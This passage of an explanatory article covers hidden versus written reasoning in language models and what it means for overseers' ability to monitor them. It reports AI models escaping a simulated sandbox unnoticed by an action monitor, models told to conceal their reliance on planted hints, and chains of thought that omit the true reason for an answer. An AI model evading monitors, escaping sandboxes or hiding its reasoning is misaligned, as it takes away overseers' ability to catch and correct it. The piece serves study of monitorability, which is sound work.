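The advantage comes from the fact that a language model normally picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated, so it can give a different result each time. Suppose the task is to estimate how many rows of ten red or blue cells have no two red cells side by side. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible rows. A model could write 100 random rows and check each one. If 14 passed, it would estimate 14% of 1,024, or about 143, which is close to the correct number, 144.

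A hidden loop with no random element does the same thing on every run, so running it 100 times gives no more information than running it once. Ordinary text generation already includes randomness. Designers can also add it to a hidden state, as Takashiro and colleagues do by starting theirs from random numbers.

On ordinary questions, hidden reasoning can come close to written reasoning without always matching it. Ferreira and colleagues compared versions of a Llama model with one billion parameters, using two methods of hidden reasoning called CODI and SIM-CoT:

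| Reasoning | School mathematics | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 68.3% |
| Written | 61.9% | 62.9% |
| Hidden, CODI | 55.5% | 66.4% |
| Hidden, SIM-CoT | 56.1% | 64.4% |

In mathematics, the versions with hidden reasoning got more than four fifths of the benefit of written reasoning. On the common-sense questions, the model did best with no reasoning. CODI and SIM-CoT both learn from written solutions, so they still need written reasoning during training, but not when the model is in use.

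Engdahl and colleagues describe a compromise between written and unwritten reasoning called Abstract-CoT, in which a model writes short sequences of tokens from a special vocabulary that it learns. It came close to the performance of ordinary written reasoning with up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens. But the tokens are not words, so a person can't read them directly.

### Inkling 2 Mini

Hidden and written reasoning can work together in a general-purpose model. On 20 November 2026, Thinking Machines Lab, Mira Murati's AI company, released Inkling 2 Mini, a looped Transformer that writes text and code. According to the company's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), the model has 26.4 billion parameters but uses only 3.4 billion for each token. It fits in about 20 gigabytes of memory and runs on a laptop.

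*Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim* (Constantin, 2026) describes the model's 24 layers, which are arranged in four blocks of six. Each token goes through the first and last blocks once and the two middle blocks three times, so the effective depth is 12 + 3 × 12 = 48 layers. The company also trained a version without loops, which cost 7.5% less to train but needed 2.4 times as much computation in use to match the looped one. By the developer's own measurements, looping was therefore worthwhile for a model that many people will run.

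Thinking Machines reports that Inkling 2 Mini solved 48.2% of the tasks in the programming test DeepSWE v1.1, more than any other open model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. In a research version that can run different numbers of loops, extra loops improved results on long texts, including a test that requires searching a graph, but not on tests of factual knowledge. That makes sense if facts are stored in the parameters, since extra loops reuse the same parameters.

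The company also says that looping lets the model reach the right answer with fewer tokens. However, an outside test, Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026), found that a looped model can still write a great deal. Inkling scored level with Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B on an index of several benchmarks and used about 2.8 times less computation, but it wrote about 152,000 tokens per task, about 38% more than Qwen. The two models differ in much more than their loops, so the result doesn't show that looping makes a model write more.

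BDH-CQ's price advantage also depends on which model it is compared with. Inkling and Qwen both scored 20, at $0.59 and $3.53 per task, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, at its maximum setting, scored 28 and cost $0.15.

### Why overseers read the text

Written reasoning takes a lot of computation, but people and other AI systems can read it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued that this gives developers an unusual opportunity to catch a model that intends to misbehave. For instance, a model may write down its plan to cheat on a programming test before it acts. They also warned that reading the reasoning misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity could disappear. They asked developers to consider how their design decisions affect this opportunity.

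Researchers call this property monitorability. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines it as the degree to which people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A chain of thought is only one kind of evidence, but it can reveal a plan before the model carries it out.

A written chain of thought can look complete, though, and still omit the reason for the answer. If a user asks a mathematics question and adds that they think the answer is 1,020, the model may adopt that answer and then write a derivation that never mentions the suggestion. Anyone reading it would think the model had worked the answer out.

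BDH-CQ returns only grids, without even an unreliable account of its reasoning. Different rules can produce the same grid, so researchers may need dozens of altered puzzles to infer which rule it followed.

### More reasoning without text

Models that write out their reasoning are also becoming able to do more without writing it out. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's pre-release tests of leading models and reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

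One way to measure unwritten reasoning is to have a model solve problems without writing any working, and rate the hardest it can solve by how long a skilled person would need. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

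These figures are rough. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports AISI's estimate of 30 minutes and, using a wider set of tasks, puts Astra's limit probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The limit is hard to locate because Astra solved nearly everything in that set. Astra clearly surpassed earlier models on tasks including puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. So BDH-CQ isn't the only model that can solve such puzzles without writing out its steps, although Astra is a large general-purpose model and BDH-CQ is very small.

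OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models that are better at predicting text after their initial training are also better at reasoning without writing, and that some changes to the architecture also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling what its chain of thought reveals. The researchers call both abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but they expect chains of thought to become less useful to overseers as models improve.

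Every Transformer does some hidden computation between one token and the next, and a better model can fit more reasoning into it. Keeping the current architecture therefore wouldn't by itself keep the reasoning visible, which weakens the case for treating only written reasoning as safe.

If the written reasoning becomes less informative, overseers have to rely more on what a model does. AISI also tested how well this works by asking models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts their actions, while a monitor watched only those actions. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a version with its safeguards switched off, which still refused to try in 64% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most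 complicated actions, but the result is still a poor sign for overseers who would have to work without readable reasoning.

### Whether loops make it worse

OpenAI says that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Some researchers suspect that Astra is a looped Transformer, and *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a press report to that effect. There is no public comparison of Astra with and without loops, so we don't know whether they make it harder to monitor.

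Smaller models allow a fairer test. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) studied ByteDance's Ouro models, which can be run with different numbers of loops. On five of their eight tasks, they gave the model the correct answer, presented as a user's guess. Another model then read the chain of thought and judged whether it disclosed using the guess.

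Their score allows for questions that the model could have answered anyway. Suppose it is right half the time without the guess and every time with it. The guess then accounts for at least half of its correct answers, and a perfect monitor should flag at least that many:

```
share of correct answers due to the guess   (1.0 − 0.5) / 1.0  =  0.5
share that the monitor flags                                      0.3
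monitorability score                        0.3 / 0.5          =  60%
```

On most tasks, doubling the loops from the usual four to eight made little difference to this score. On three it fell, but only when the researchers had told the model to conceal what it was relying on. These are the results for the smaller Ouro model when it received a direct instruction to do so:

| Task | Four loops | Eight loops |
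|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

Wang and colleagues could not attribute the falls to harder questions, more wrong answers or shorter chains of thought. Extra loops may therefore help a model hide something if it is trying to. But when they compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth, they found no sign that looped models were generally harder to monitor. That comparison is less precise because the models also differed in training.

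The results from Thinking Machines are similarly mixed. Without written reasoning, the research model's limit rose from tasks that take a person 16 seconds to tasks that take 37 seconds when it made three passes instead of one. With more loops, its chain of thought became shorter but stayed legible, and it showed no increase in sabotage when working as an agent. This is mildly reassuring, but a legible chain of thought can still omit important reasoning. The gain from looping was also small compared with the gap between this model and Astra, whose limit is in the tens of minutes, although the tests were different.

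*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that how hard a model is to monitor depends on its effective depth, so a 32-layer model that runs twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model that runs once, and may be slightly easier. That fits the comparison between Ouro and ordinary models. The essay also gives a reason to worry about loops in particular. Making an ordinary model deeper means training a new one, but if a model has been trained for many loops, a company under competitive pressure could add more with almost no effort.

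Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes tracking this by measuring the longest chain of consecutive computation a model can carry out without putting anything into readable form. Unlike monitorability, this measure can be calculated from a model's design before training starts. For Inkling 2 Mini, a crude version would be 48 layers per token. For BDH-CQ, it would cover everything between reading the puzzle and producing the grid, and nobody outside Pathway can calculate it because the number of revisions is secret.

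### Reading the hidden state directly

Researchers with access to a model can still examine its hidden reasoning, which is recorded as numbers. They can train a probe, a small classifier that learns to detect a particular behaviour from the model's internal activity. They can also translate the hidden states into words, for example by applying the model's output layer to an intermediate state to see which token it would have produced. SIM-CoT instead trains a separate decoder to reconstruct a written step from each hidden step.

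Ferreira and colleagues compared these methods on the Llama models from the earlier table, after training the models further so that all of them would use hints often. They used hints like the one about 1,020 and counted a model as relying on a hint if it gave the hinted answer with the hint but not without it. The monitors had to identify these cases from a single run with the hint.

The probe was the most consistent monitor, whether the model reasoned in text, in hidden states or not at all. In mathematics, a monitor that read the written steps could do as well, because a model that copies an answer often writes steps that don't lead to it. Written steps helped a monitor less on common-sense questions, because several lines of reasoning can plausibly support the same answer. Translating the hidden states into words made up for the missing text in mathematics but not on common-sense questions.

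The researchers conclude that the task, and how much access the monitor has to the model's internals, matter more than whether the reasoning is written. This is encouraging for hidden reasoning, but the models were small and had learned to rely heavily on one kind of hint. The probe also needs labelled examples of the behaviour it is meant to detect, so a probe for hints will miss other behaviour. Someone reading a chain of thought can notice a plan that nobody had thought to look for. On unfamiliar data, the monitors' performance largely held up in mathematics but got worse on the common-sense questions.

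Researchers can also study a looped model by comparing its state after each pass. Outsiders can do this with Inkling 2 Mini and Thinking Machines' variable-loop research model, because the company has released the parameters of both, but not with BDH-CQ, which they can reach only through an API. The work on single synapses in BDH suggests that Pathway's architecture might be comparatively easy to interpret, but Pathway has published no such analysis of BDH-CQ's memory or workspace.

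### A small risk in a puzzle solver

None of this makes BDH-CQ dangerous. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) is about agents that carry out long tasks with growing autonomy, whereas BDH-CQ only turns coloured grids into other coloured grids and can't misuse tools or deceive anyone. The main practical loss is that a user who doesn't know the solution to a puzzle gets an answer without an explanation, which matters little if the user can easily check the answer.

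The loss would be greater in the systems that Pathway hopes to build. If an AI travel planner cancelled the wrong hotel, its owner would want to know whether it had misread the booking, applied a bad rule or followed an instruction hidden in an email. The final itinerary wouldn't show which of these had happened. To find out, Pathway and any outside auditor would need access to either readable steps or well-tested tools for examining the hidden state.

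Engdahl and colleagues suggest that future BDH systems could reason in hidden states and produce text when communication, verification or tool use requires it. This could keep much of the saving, since the model would write only when needed. But a model that has already reached its answer could produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it got there. Pathway could test for this as Ferreira and colleagues did, by planting a hint that changes the answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it.
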